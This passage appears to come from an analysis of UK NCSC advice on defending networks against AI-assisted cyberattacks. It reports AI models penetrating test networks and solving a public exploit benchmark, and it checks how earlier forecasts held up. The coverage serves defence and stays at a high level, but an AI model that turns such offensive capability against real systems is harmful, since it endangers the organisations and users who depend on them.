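- Disconnect from the internet whatever doesn't need to be there, or put it behind a login system. Monitor what remains continuously and install security updates within hours instead of days.
- Replace or take offline any old internet-facing system that nobody can scan, update or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside it.
- Strengthen the rest of the network with better login methods and tested backups, and practise responding to an incident.

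The agency acknowledges that little of this is new, but it considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Organisations may therefore need to reconsider risks they previously accepted.

The advice starts with the boundary between the network and the internet. The Zero Energy results are weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but they still give a reason for this order. If a strong model can get through a well-built internal network, organisations have more reason to stop it before it enters. OpenAI's tests support the emphasis on fast updates. In the public test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, the model received the fix for each flaw along with a short description. Software makers reveal much the same information when they release an update, and from then on every organisation that hasn't installed it is easier to attack.

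### How earlier forecasts fared

The NCSC has made forecasts of this kind since January 2024, when it predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In 2025, it expected AI to keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027, which would increase the frequency and intensity of threats. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency reported in November 2026 fits the later forecast, but came after the two-year period of the earlier one. Both forecasts are hard to prove wrong because the agency didn't say how large an increase it expected or from what starting point.

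The NCSC's 2025 forecast also predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that couldn't. GCHQ later warned of a similar divide, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so this warning is not separate evidence that the divide has widened.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. In September, Martin noted that it was still unclear what that transformation would involve. The British report of more AI-assisted attacks came in November. The warning's timing looks about right if that increase counts as the start of a transformation, and otherwise premature.

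Forecasts of what models can do in tests, by contrast, have been too low. AISI had to shorten its estimated doubling time within three months, the next leading models exceeded even the revised trend, and models solved Zero Energy sooner than the institute had expected. These three errors are not independent, because a single acceleration since late 2025 could explain them all. Even if they were independent, and AISI's forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, three underestimates in a row would happen one time in eight. A forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time will be too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows.
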